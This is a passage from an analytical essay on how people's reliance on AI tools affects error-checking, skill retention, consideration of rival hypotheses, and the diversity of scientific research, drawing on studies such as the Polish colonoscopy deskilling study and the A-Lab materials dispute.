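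Whether hedging helps depends on where the machine hedges. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and hedges on 20. If it hedges on six of the wrong answers, someone who checks only the hedged answers will come across those six errors. If it hedges at random, the same person will come across only about two. The chatbot states the remaining wrong answers with full confidence, four in the first case and about eight in the second. A reader who has learned to treat a hedge as the signal to check will be less likely than before to check those.

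### Clarity as a signal to stop

Smooth writing might also discourage questions by making people feel that they understand. *The Seductions of Clarity* (Nguyen, 2021) gives a philosophical account of how this could happen. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people need some way to decide when they have thought enough. Nguyen proposes that they often go by feeling, continuing while they are confused and stopping once things seem clear.

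People can feel that they understand something when they don't. This is unavoidable, because they could only be sure that they fully understood it by investigating it exhaustively, and the feeling saves them from doing that. So anyone who can produce the feeling artificially can get people to stop investigating before they find the flaws. Real understanding lets people sort new cases easily, see how facts connect, and explain things quickly. A false system of ideas can give the same sense of ease, and may do so better than a true one because it doesn't have to fit the facts. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories and the numerical scores that bureaucracies use to rank things. He adds that an environment can have this effect without anyone intending it, which is more likely with a chatbot.

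He supports the idea partly with psychological research on *fluency*, the ease with which people process information. People are more likely to believe a statement if it is familiar or set in a legible typeface. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach argue that fluency is a good guide to truth when a person meets more true claims than false ones, and a better one as the proportion of true claims rises.

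Readers can learn less from the fluency of a chatbot's answer than from the fluency of a person's. People who write easily about a subject often know it well, so a clumsy explanation is a reason to be wary. A language model can write as smoothly about a film detail it has invented as about simple arithmetic. If a model is right 95% of the time and its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, its fluent answers are also right 95% of the time, so fluency doesn't help a reader spot the errors. The danger is that readers may treat ease of reading as evidence and skip a check that would have told them something.

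The 2026 experiments fit Nguyen's account but don't test it well. People became more confident and gave up the option of suspending judgement, as they would if a feeling had led them to stop thinking. But a one-line answer about a turtle's colour contains nothing to understand, so trust alone could have produced the same result. Shaw and Nave's puzzles are a better test because ChatGPT gave reasons as well as answers. However, Shaw and Nave had no version without the reasons, and they asked people how confident they were, not whether the explanation seemed clear. The dermatology physicians who gave up right answers when CORA's sources seemed to support a wrong one are perhaps a stronger example, but those sources offered apparent evidence as well as clarity.

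Nguyen presents his idea as a supposition that needs more empirical work. The most useful experiment would give people either a clear or an awkward version of the same wrong explanation and record how long they kept looking for evidence. It should also include correct explanations, because clarity saves time when it leads people to stop at a right answer. The experiment would work poorly on subjects where mistakes quickly become obvious. As Nguyen points out, people discover a bad theory of bridge-building when bridges fall down, but a mistaken view about morality or society may never be tested that way. Much of what people ask chatbots to interpret is of this second kind, so a reader who stops looking too early may never discover the mistake.

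## Do people lose the ability to check?

A person who misses a chatbot's mistake may have been able to spot it but not bothered to look, may have lost the skill to spot it in the past few years, or, as a beginner, may never have had that skill. An employer who wants to prevent the next miss has to know which explanation applies. *Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task, so the word fits only the second case.

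Each explanation needs different evidence. People who don't bother to check should improve as soon as they have a reason to, as Shaw and Nave's participants did to some extent when they earned money for right answers. People who have lost a skill will do worse without the machine than they once did, however hard they try. To show this, researchers need an earlier test of the same people and a comparison with colleagues who never had the machine, because performance also changes for other reasons. People who never learned the skill have no better earlier score, so researchers have to compare beginners who trained with the machine with those who trained without it.

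Reviewers of medical AI have started to separate these cases. *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) uses "upskilling inhibition" for the loss of chances to learn. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes a New England Journal of Medicine review, which warns that trainees who rely on language models may end up "never-skilled", or "mis-skilled" if they adopt the model's errors. A mis-skilled doctor may be the worst checker, because the machine's mistake will match what the doctor believes.

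### The operator who gets only the hard cases

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic argument for why automation weakens the people who supervise it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires skill that fades without use. When experienced operators change the output of a process, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new level. When beginners do it, the output swings above and below the target. An expert who has spent years watching a machine may therefore perform like a beginner again when it fails. If the output then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or their own adjustments are clumsy.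 Because operators take over only when something has probably gone wrong, they also need more skill than on an ordinary day.

Knowledge fades in the same way, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge also thought that operators learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. The automated plants of her time worked partly because their operators had learned by controlling the process by hand, and later operators would not have that experience.

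Even a fully skilled operator needs time to understand the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. An operator who has to take over immediately must act on very little information.

The problem gets worse as machines improve, because operators step in less often. An operator who has to step in every week takes the controls about 50 times a year, while one who steps in every five years gets almost no practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. Some operators seem to have wanted the practice. At one plant she knew of, they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

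Her other argument applies even to people who stay in practice. If a company installs a computer because human judgement isn't good enough, she asked, how can a human judge whether the computer's decisions are right? She called this "an impossible task". That is too strong as a general rule, because checking an answer is often easier than producing it. The officers of the Royal Majesty could not have worked out a position from satellite signals, but they could have checked the ship's position against the Loran-C. Her point holds better where the only way to check a conclusion is to redo the whole analysis.

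*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument. Bainbridge cites studies for some of its steps, but she did not follow operators over time to see whether their skills declined as she described.

### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from doctors in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

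At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the equipment switched the AI on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how doctors did without the AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The study left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the AI arrived, while doctors got used to the system. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

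| Period | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Doctors' adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with AI, they found adenomas no more often than they had before it was introduced.

The patients examined without AI in the later period were also slightly younger (median age 59 against 62), which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men (45.4% against 38.0%), which would raise it. After Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could not fully adjust for differences in the reasons.

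The increased workload is a more serious objection. The centres did 795 of these colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one. Poland had suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. Doctors may have hurried, or the patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. But the doctors' total workload may have grown less than the number of these colonoscopies did, because the suspended screening had presumably taken up time too. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would help to show whether they hurried.

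A few doctors also account for much of the fall. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues concede that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good spell gives way to an ordinary one. That would explain why the best centres fell furthest, but it would explain the overall fall only if the doctors as a group had done unusually well in the autumn.

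Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such systems become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without them, which describes a drop in effort. In answer to another objection, they argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months, which would also count against deskilling. The doctors may have got used to a box appearing on the screen and searched less actively on days without the AI, a habit they might lose within a week of giving up the AI.

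*Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI beyond the Polish study, and it adds seasonal variation to the possible explanations for that study's result. Yuichi Mori, one of the study's co-authors, said in a Scientific American article that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. Other evidence that reviewers classify as deskilling often shows something else. For example, a scoping review by Heudel cites a 12% rise in radiologists' false alarms when an AI gave them wrong prompts. Those radiologists were following the AI, which doesn't show that they had become worse at reading scans without it.

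### What office workers report

Most office work has no equivalent of a detection rate, so researchers have asked people about their thinking instead. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI tools at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of that use. THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025) reports that workers with more confidence in the AI applied less critical thinking to its output, and those with more confidence in their own skills applied more. According to The Decoder, people also described spending less effort on finding information and solving problems, and more on verifying the AI's answers and fitting them into their work.

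These are people's own accounts of how much effort they made. Lee and colleagues did not test whether participants could catch errors, or whether they had been better at it a year earlier. Workers may also want to spend less effort when a tool drafts routine emails. 404 Media's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Makes Human Cognition “Atrophied and Unprepared”* presents a prediction as a finding. The phrase quoted in the headline comes from a passage where the researchers explain Bainbridge's argument about the "irony of automation".

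The link with self-confidence may also reflect skills that people already had. Skilled workers may check more because they are good at it, which fits the calculation that weaker checkers have less reason to check. The survey can't show whether using AI made anyone less able.

### Learning to code with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python programming library that none of them had used. They randomly gave half of the developers a chatbot that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library, reading code, and finding errors in it.

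The developers with the chatbot scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin call this 17%, although it is about 15% of the total. The gap was widest on finding errors, the part of the quiz closest to checking a machine's work. The developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. The chatbot did not save a significant amount of time on average, though everyone who had it finished both tasks, and four of the 26 without it did not.

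Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the developers who had the chatbot by how they used it:

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
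| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people in the lower half of the table averaged about 69%. I calculate from these scores and the overall gap that the developers who had no AI scored roughly the same.

The developers chose how to use the chatbot, though, so those who asked about concepts may already have been better or more curious programmers. The groups had only two to seven people each, so the exact scores mean little.

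The experiment is better evidence about failing to learn than about losing a skill. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would have lasted a month. Shen and Tamkin also told participants to work as fast as possible and paid them a flat fee. Someone who expected to use the library again the next week might have taken more trouble to understand it. More than half the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior. Developers at every level of experience scored lower on average with the chatbot, so experience did not make up for skipping the practice.

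### What would show lasting decay?

To show that a machine erodes a skill, researchers would have to test people without it several times over months and compare them with similar people who never had it. They should assign the machine at random, and pay for accuracy during the tests so that low effort doesn't look like lost ability. At the end, they should take the machine away. If people recover within days, they had probably stopped paying attention, while a slow recovery would suggest that they had to relearn something.

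None of these studies meets that standard. Budzyń and colleagues measured unaided work over months, but had no group of doctors who went without the AI throughout. Shen and Tamkin had a randomised control group, but their experiment lasted about an hour. Lee and colleagues didn't test anyone's skill.

A trial would need about 6,600 unaided colonoscopies to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point drop in adenoma detection, over and above any change among doctors without AI. That means roughly 1,650 from each group before the AI arrived and as many again afterwards. Allowing for differences between doctors would raise the total. Budzyń and colleagues studied 1,443 unaided colonoscopies.

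It would also be hard to keep the control group away from AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot about a quarter did, despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check whether people were using AI. An employer could hardly monitor its staff's screens that closely for six months.

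### Does it matter if the machine is better?

Losing a skill may do no harm if the machine does the task better and never needs checking. Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, raises this possibility in Teddy Rosenbluth's article *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*. Many doctors today would struggle to examine a heart without a stethoscope, which 18th-century doctors did, and he considers such losses harmless.

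Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports a more recent example from the surgeon Nabil Chehade. Chehade used to worry that young surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says they no longer need to, because the technology can handle many of those complications.

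There is also evidence that a human check can make results worse. Medical Economics describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. Adding a person lowered performance when the AI alone outperformed people alone, though combining the two improved results when people were better. A hospital whose AI outperforms its doctors would gain little by training them to overrule it.

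This argument holds if a machine is better in all the cases that matter and stays better. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist who published an editorial alongside the Polish study, doubts that AI will stay better. He told Rosenbluth that developers train an algorithm for a particular moment, and that its performance may worsen as the world changes, so people will have to supervise it for a long time. A stethoscope does not have this problem. The experiments in the meta-analysis don't settle this, because an AI that beats people in a test may not beat them two years later. Perhaps only a few people need to keep the skill, since one well-trained team could test a system that thousands of doctors use.

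It isn't clear that AI improves colonoscopy. Doctors in Poland found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they had AI. A few months later, they found them in 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it. If the AI caused the decline, its 25.3% should be compared with the earlier 28.4%, although anyone who saw only the later figures would think it helped. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomised trials have a similar problem, and that part of the average 8.1-point gain they found with AI may have come from doctors getting worse on the days without it. To find out whether its AI helps, a hospital would therefore need to compare it with doctors who have not been using AI, or with records from before it arrived.

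## Do people consider fewer hypotheses once a machine has given an answer?

Even people who still have the skill to check a machine's conclusion often need another explanation of the same evidence to compare it with. Seeing the machine's answer early may stop them from thinking of one. This is harder to show than over-reliance, because most experiments record people's final answers but not the alternatives they considered.

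### Why rival explanations matter

In *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890), the geologist Thomas Chamberlin described how investigators go wrong even when no machine has given them an answer. They quickly explain a new fact and grow fond of the explanation, as a parent does of a child. They then notice the facts that fit and neglect the ones that don't, until the explanation determines what they look for. Chamberlin called this the method of the ruling theory. Scientists of his day preferred to use a single "working hypothesis" as a guide to finding more facts, but he thought it could easily become a ruling theory too.

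Chamberlin's remedy was to keep *multiple working hypotheses*, developing every reasonable explanation from the start and testing them against one another. An investigator who has developed several explanations is less likely to favour one. The method also helps when something has more than one cause. Geologists of the time disagreed about whether old river valleys, glaciers or a sagging of the earth's crust had formed the basins of the Great Lakes, and Chamberlin thought that all three had contributed. A geologist who considered only glaciers would have found good evidence for them and stopped looking for other causes.

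He admitted that the method has drawbacks. Several lines of thought are hard to put into words at once, and young students would rather hear that glaciers scooped out the lakes than work out how much each cause contributed.

Chamberlin's explanation doesn't fully apply to machines. People don't come up with the conclusions a program gives them, so they might find these easier to give up than their own. But he also observed that people who find one cause at work tend to be satisfied with it, and that could happen even if a program found the cause.

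The biophysicist John Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned Chamberlin's advice into a routine. A scientist thinks up alternative hypotheses, designs and runs an experiment whose possible results would each rule out at least one of them, and repeats the process with the hypotheses that remain. For example, after James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953 that DNA has two strands, biologists could ask whether the strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl designed an experiment to test this and found that the strands separate.

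Platt believed that this habit was the main reason molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so much faster than other fields. According to a later assessment, *Strong Inference: rationale or inspiration?*, critics have accused him of idealising those fields and getting some of the history wrong. His advice doesn't depend on the history, though, because evidence can't help anyone choose between two explanations that predict it equally well.

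### What a missing rival does to the odds

Suppose a factory pump vibrates oddly, and a diagnostic program lists a worn bearing as the cause. A worn bearing produces this vibration 80% of the time, and a healthy pump produces it 10% of the time. If the engineer initially thought the two were equally likely, the probability of a worn bearing is now 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, which seems a good reason to order a new bearing.

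But a loose mounting would produce the same vibration 70% of the time. If the engineer compares a worn bearing with a loose mounting, again starting from equal odds, the probability of a worn bearing is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.7), or 53%. The program's explanation fits the evidence as well as before, but the engineer was confident in it only because the alternative was chance, which explained the vibration poorly.

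Collecting more evidence of the same kind makes this mistake worse. If a second, independent reading shows the same vibration, an engineer who has considered only chance as an alternative will be 98% sure that the bearing is worn, while one who has also considered a loose mounting will be 57% sure. A better test is to tighten the mounting and see whether the vibration continues. If it would continue 90% of the time with a worn bearing and 10% with a loose mounting, and it does continue, the probability of a worn bearing rises from 53% to 91%. An engineer who never thought of the mounting would have no reason to run this test.

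Overlooking a rival explanation does most harm when it is common and predicts the evidence nearly as well as the machine's explanation does. If worn bearings were ten times as common as loose mountings, an engineer who ignored the mounting would lose little, because the probability of worn bearings after one reading would be 92% even with the mounting taken into account.

In medicine, *premature closure* means accepting a diagnosis before ruling out other reasonable ones, such as attributing chest pain to a patient's known heartburn without considering the heart. People also do this without machines, so researchers have to compare how many alternatives people consider with and without a machine's answer.

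### Pilots who were shown a route

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) reports a study of 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots used a computer tool to reroute an aircraft around bad weather, with ten randomly assigned to each of three versions. In the first, pilots drew routes on a map, and the computer worked out the time and fuel. In the second, they could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The third had both functions, and the computer also suggested a route as soon as the case began.

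All the pilots worked through the same four cases. The researchers counted how many in each group of ten worked out routes of more than one kind, such as one north of the storm and one south of it:

| Case | Drew their own routes | Could ask for a route | Received a route automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Total out of 40 | 23 | 13 | 22 |

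In the first two cases, pilots with more help from the computer explored less, but in the last two, those who received a route automatically explored the most. Part of the reason may be how the researchers counted. A pilot who starts with the computer's route on the screen needs to draw only one more to have explored two kinds, while a pilot with a blank map has to draw both. The pilots who could ask for a route explored least overall, perhaps because the route they requested already gave them what they wanted.

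In the first case, the biggest change was in whether pilots questioned the forecast, and counting routes also doesn't show this. All 30 pilots went north of the storm. Of the 20 who had the computer's help in finding a route, 18 took the one it proposed. Only two of the ten who drew their own took that route, and six kept farther from the storm. Pilots drawing a route had to choose each leg in turn. At one point they had to zoom in on a map where the shorter leg passed close to the storm, and several then wondered what would happen if the storm moved farther than forecast. The pilots with the computer's help mostly looked at a finished route on a map of the whole country and thought it looked fine. They had access to the same weather data, but nothing in their task led them to ask whether the forecast might be wrong.

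Layton and colleagues considered all the routes chosen in this case reasonable. In the second case, the computer clearly helped. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, into headwinds, and used about 3% more fuel than they would have going north. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots went north. Eight of the ten who drew their own routes had considered both directions, but three of the ten never looked at the wind map, and considering both directions is little use without checking the winds.

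In the third case, which was designed to mislead the pilots, the computer treated the forecast as certain and suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms that might merge. Four of the ten pilots who were automatically given this route chose it, as did three of the ten who could ask for routes and one of the ten who drew their own. With groups this small, the difference between one and four could easily be due to chance.

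Some of the four pilots who chose the computer's route had first worked out a second route, to the west, and rejected it because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near the end. They then went back to the computer's route without asking what would happen if the storms on either side of it moved, so they tested it less strictly than the western one. At least one of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route. Layton and colleagues called "overreliance" too shallow a label because these pilots had not followed the computer blindly.

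The researchers suggested that the computer should offer the best route of each kind, so that pilots would have to compare them. They also warned that pilots might then fail to look beyond those routes or notice that one was poor. Three decades later, Shi and colleagues found a problem similar to the second, in that raters who saw several candidate answers seldom picked the right one if the model's top answer was wrong.

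### Does a language model narrow people's thinking?

Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, argue that a language model may displace people's own ideas when it answers while they are still working out what they think. A person's early thoughts about a mass of information are usually vague. When the model turns them into a clear statement, it may add hypotheses the person never had. In a criminal investigation, for example, a model might connect the clues into a story by assuming whatever is missing, and investigators who read a confident version might then relate every later clue to it.

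This is a position paper without an experiment. Its argument rests partly on earlier research on people who analyse information together, which found that seeing a colleague's insight too early can lead people to focus on it without checking its quality. If that is right, the problem comes from seeing an answer too early, whether it comes from a colleague or a machine.

In a 2024 experiment by Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, people who had an AI image generator while thinking up designs produced fewer and less varied ideas than people without one. They also stuck more closely to an example the researchers had shown them at the start. But a design task has no right answer, so the result doesn't show that people with AI would overlook the correct explanation of something.

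The best contrary evidence comes from medicine. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff et al., 2025), clinicians listed possible diagnoses for difficult published cases, first without help. They then revised their lists using search engines and other standard resources, and some also used a language model. Those with the language model ended up with more complete lists, which more often included the right diagnosis.

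The difference may come from the order of work. Suppose a doctor thinks of three diagnoses, and a model lists five, two of which are also on the doctor's list. A doctor who writes their own list first and then adds the model's will have six. A doctor who reads the model's list first may be satisfied with its five and never think of the sixth. McDuff's clinicians wrote their own lists first, and the dermatology physicians also had to answer before they saw CORA's advice.

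The form of the output may matter as well. McDuff and colleagues asked for a list and the model supplied one, so clinicians had a reason to keep adding to it. A single diagnosis with a confident explanation gives no such reason. But a list is probably not enough by itself, since Shi's raters also had several candidates. They had to choose one answer, which is harder than adding a good suggestion to a list, as McDuff's clinicians could do.

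McDuff's study can't separate these explanations, because every clinician wrote a list first and everyone who used the model received a list from it. Researchers could separate them by having some people write down their own hypotheses before they see the model's and others afterwards, and by giving half of each group one model answer and the other half several. They should count the hypotheses that did not come from the model, because a longer list may contain only the model's ideas. They should also check whether the list includes the correct hypothesis, because in medicine a long list of wrong diagnoses can lead to needless tests.

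### The A-Lab's new materials

Even a person who asks a machine for every alternative depends on which ones the machine can compare. This was a central problem in a dispute over the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley. Its robots mix and heat powdered ingredients and measure the product with X-rays. Software then judges whether the lab has made the target material, and changes the recipe if it has not. In November 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that in 17 days the lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 that computers had predicted.

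The lab identified its products by powder X-ray diffraction. A crystalline powder scatters X-rays strongly at certain angles, which gives a pattern of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged. In a method called Rietveld refinement, software adjusts a proposed structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A good match shows that the structure could have produced the pattern, but doesn't rule out other structures.

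Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They objected to the reasoning as well as the measurements, arguing that the A-Lab team had used a *positive testing strategy*, which looks only for evidence that confirms a hypothesis. They thought the team should have asked whether any known material that could form under the same conditions, or the unreacted ingredients, would explain each pattern equally well.

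Critics most often thought the A-Lab team had overlooked the possibility that a product was a disordered version of the same compound. In an ordered crystal, two metals occupy separate positions in a repeating arrangement, while in a disordered one they share the same positions at random. The A-Lab's targets were ordered structures from the Materials Project, a database of computed materials that contains no disordered compounds of this kind. The team treated a target as new if it was missing from a standard catalogue of known crystals, but that catalogue also lacks many known disordered compounds.

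Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 samples that the A-Lab paper counted as full successes:

| Problem | Samples affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the predicted ordering, although a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| A fit so poor that it proved nothing | 18 |
| A different structure in the data files from the one predicted | 8 |
| Correctly identified, but already reported | 3 |

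One target was an ordered oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. An ordered crystal would have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees, and the measured pattern had none. The spacing of the atoms also lay about a quarter of the way from pure magnesium oxide to pure nickel oxide, as it would in a random mixture with those proportions, a kind of material chemists have studied for many years. This was close to one of Platt's crucial experiments, because the two structures would produce different results and the measurement ruled out the ordered one.

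Diffraction can't always distinguish a new compound from a known one. The predicted pattern for an ordered compound of lead, tin and antimony was almost identical to that of a disordered version that chemists had reported in the 1980s, so the measurement gave no reason to favor either. The critics preferred the known compound on the principle that nobody should infer a new material when a known one explains the data. In a third case, the critics matched the pattern with a mixture of two leftover ingredients and two known compounds, and accounted for peaks that the A-Lab's fit had missed.

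The critics did not have the original measurements, so they reconstructed the data from published graphs, and they said that their fits were not definitive. They showed that known materials could explain many of the patterns, but they did not prove that the lab had made those materials. They also thought that chemists might still make some of the predicted ordered compounds by other methods.

In *Author Correction*, published in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied for the A-Lab's team that by "new" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They also re-analysed the patterns by hand and, after peer review, reported that the platform had been right about 36 of its 40 reported successes, with four inconclusive. They had dropped one other compound because the training data had mistakenly included it. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026)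 gives the amended total as 36 compounds from 57 targets. These are not the 36 samples in the critics' count, and the matching numbers are a coincidence.

The correction withdraws the more newsworthy claim, that the lab had discovered dozens of materials unknown to science. But it does not concede that the platform misidentified most of its products, so the two sides still disagree about what the lab made. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) says that researchers using powder diffraction can assess disorder only by fitting both ordered and disordered models to the data. By that standard, a good fit to the predicted structure can't settle the disagreement, even if a person does the fitting by hand.

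The A-Lab's scientists did some of the reasoning themselves. They chose the test for novelty, and when they suspected that disorder explained a poor fit, they tried a disordered version of the target. According to the critics, in most of these cases they missed that chemists already knew the disordered version. Chemists working by hand also misread diffraction patterns, and there was no comparison group of them, so the case doesn't show that automation caused the errors. Automation probably made the errors harder to catch, because a laboratory that reports more than two new materials a day leaves little time to compare each one with the alternatives.

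Other researchers have since had similar trouble. *Experimental Evaluation* cites a study in which Prein and colleagues made 7 of 16 targets from a database, then reported that chemists had already described six of the seven. Software may help. *Dara* (2025) presents an automated way to identify the compounds in a powder using multiple hypotheses, as Chamberlin would have advised. But such a program can compare only the structures in its reference files. If those files leave out disordered compounds, every laboratory that uses them will overlook the same rival explanation.

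## Does research narrow when many scientists use the same tools?

Suppose 100 laboratories work in a field with 1,000 testable hypotheses, and each picks three at random. Together they will test about 260 different ones. Then suppose every laboratory adopts the same program, which can test ten hypotheses in the same time, but only from the 60 that it handles well. Each laboratory now tests more than three times as many hypotheses, but together they test only 60 different ones. This saves a lot of work if those 60 include most of the true hypotheses, but if they are merely the easiest to compute, any true hypotheses among the other 940 will go untested.

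Shared tools can also give everyone the same errors. If 100 laboratories measure a quantity with independent errors of about ten units, the average of their results will be off by about one unit. If they all use a program that adds three units to every result, averaging won't remove that error, and their agreement will make the wrong answer look well confirmed. Laboratories that identify powders from the same incomplete reference files would have this problem.

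A *monoculture* is a community whose members rely on the same tools or methods and so tend to share the same errors and omissions. The word comes from farming, where planting a single crop is efficient but makes the whole field vulnerable to the same pest.

### Three illusions

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, applied this idea to published proposals to have AI summarise the literature, stand in for human participants, analyse data and review papers. They argue that scientists will trust such tools because they seem to offer a way past human limits, such as personal bias and lack of time, and that this trust can produce three illusions.

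The *illusion of explanatory depth* is believing that you understand something more deeply than you do. A scientist whose model predicts an outcome with 97% accuracy may think they know why it happens, though a barometer predicts storms without explaining them. The *illusion of exploratory breadth* is believing that you are exploring every testable hypothesis when you are exploring only those that AI tools can test, like mistaking the 60 hypotheses for the 1,000. The *illusion of objectivity* is believing that a tool's results reflect no point of view, or every point of view, when they reflect those of its makers and its training data. Someone who surveys simulated people instead of real ones may think the answers represent everybody.

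Shared tools can spread choices that their users never see. For example, a team building a program that estimates people's political ideology from text has to make dozens or even hundreds of decisions about the training data and the method. Other teams adopt the program because they lack the resources to build their own, and they may not realise that other reasonable decisions would have given different results. Shared tools can also shape research without AI. When online studies became popular in social science, questionnaires became more common than measures of behaviour because they are easier to put online.

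The evidence for the three illusions is uneven. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments that support the illusion of explanatory depth. In some, people thought they understood a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it. In others, people who had searched the internet mistook access to information for knowledge. The illusion of exploratory breadth is a prediction about whole fields, and Messeri and Crockett did not test it.

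Scientists also have illusions of understanding without AI. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that precise models that predict well make this worse. A commentary on their essay, *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs*, argues that careful thinking can prevent some of these illusions, and that letting a language model do the thinking creates more of the preventable ones.

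Messeri and Crockett think the risk of a monoculture would remain even if everyone used the tools competently, because scientists who use them publish more, which spreads their kind of research.

### What 41 million papers show

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrowing of research in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study scientists who use AI, not those who develop it.

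The team trained a language model to recognise, from titles and abstracts, which papers used AI. On a sample labelled by human experts, the model achieved an F1 score of 0.875. This score combines the share of flagged papers that use AI with the share of AI papers that the model finds. If the two shares were equal, one flagged paper in eight would be a false alarm, and the model would miss one AI paper in eight. It flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total.

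Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year and received 4.84 times more citations than those who did not. Junior scientists who used AI could expect to lead a project after 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for the rest. Teams that used AI were smaller, with an average of 1.99 junior members instead of 2.89.

To measure the range of topics, the team used another language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. The team then drew batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for others. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller fields.

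The papers citing a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of research than those citing a non-AI paper, so each AI paper seems to open up about as many directions as a non-AI paper does. But the papers that followed an AI paper cited one another 22% less often, which suggests that researchers were crowding around the same popular work without building on each other's. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in topics with plentiful data, and that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding made almost no difference.

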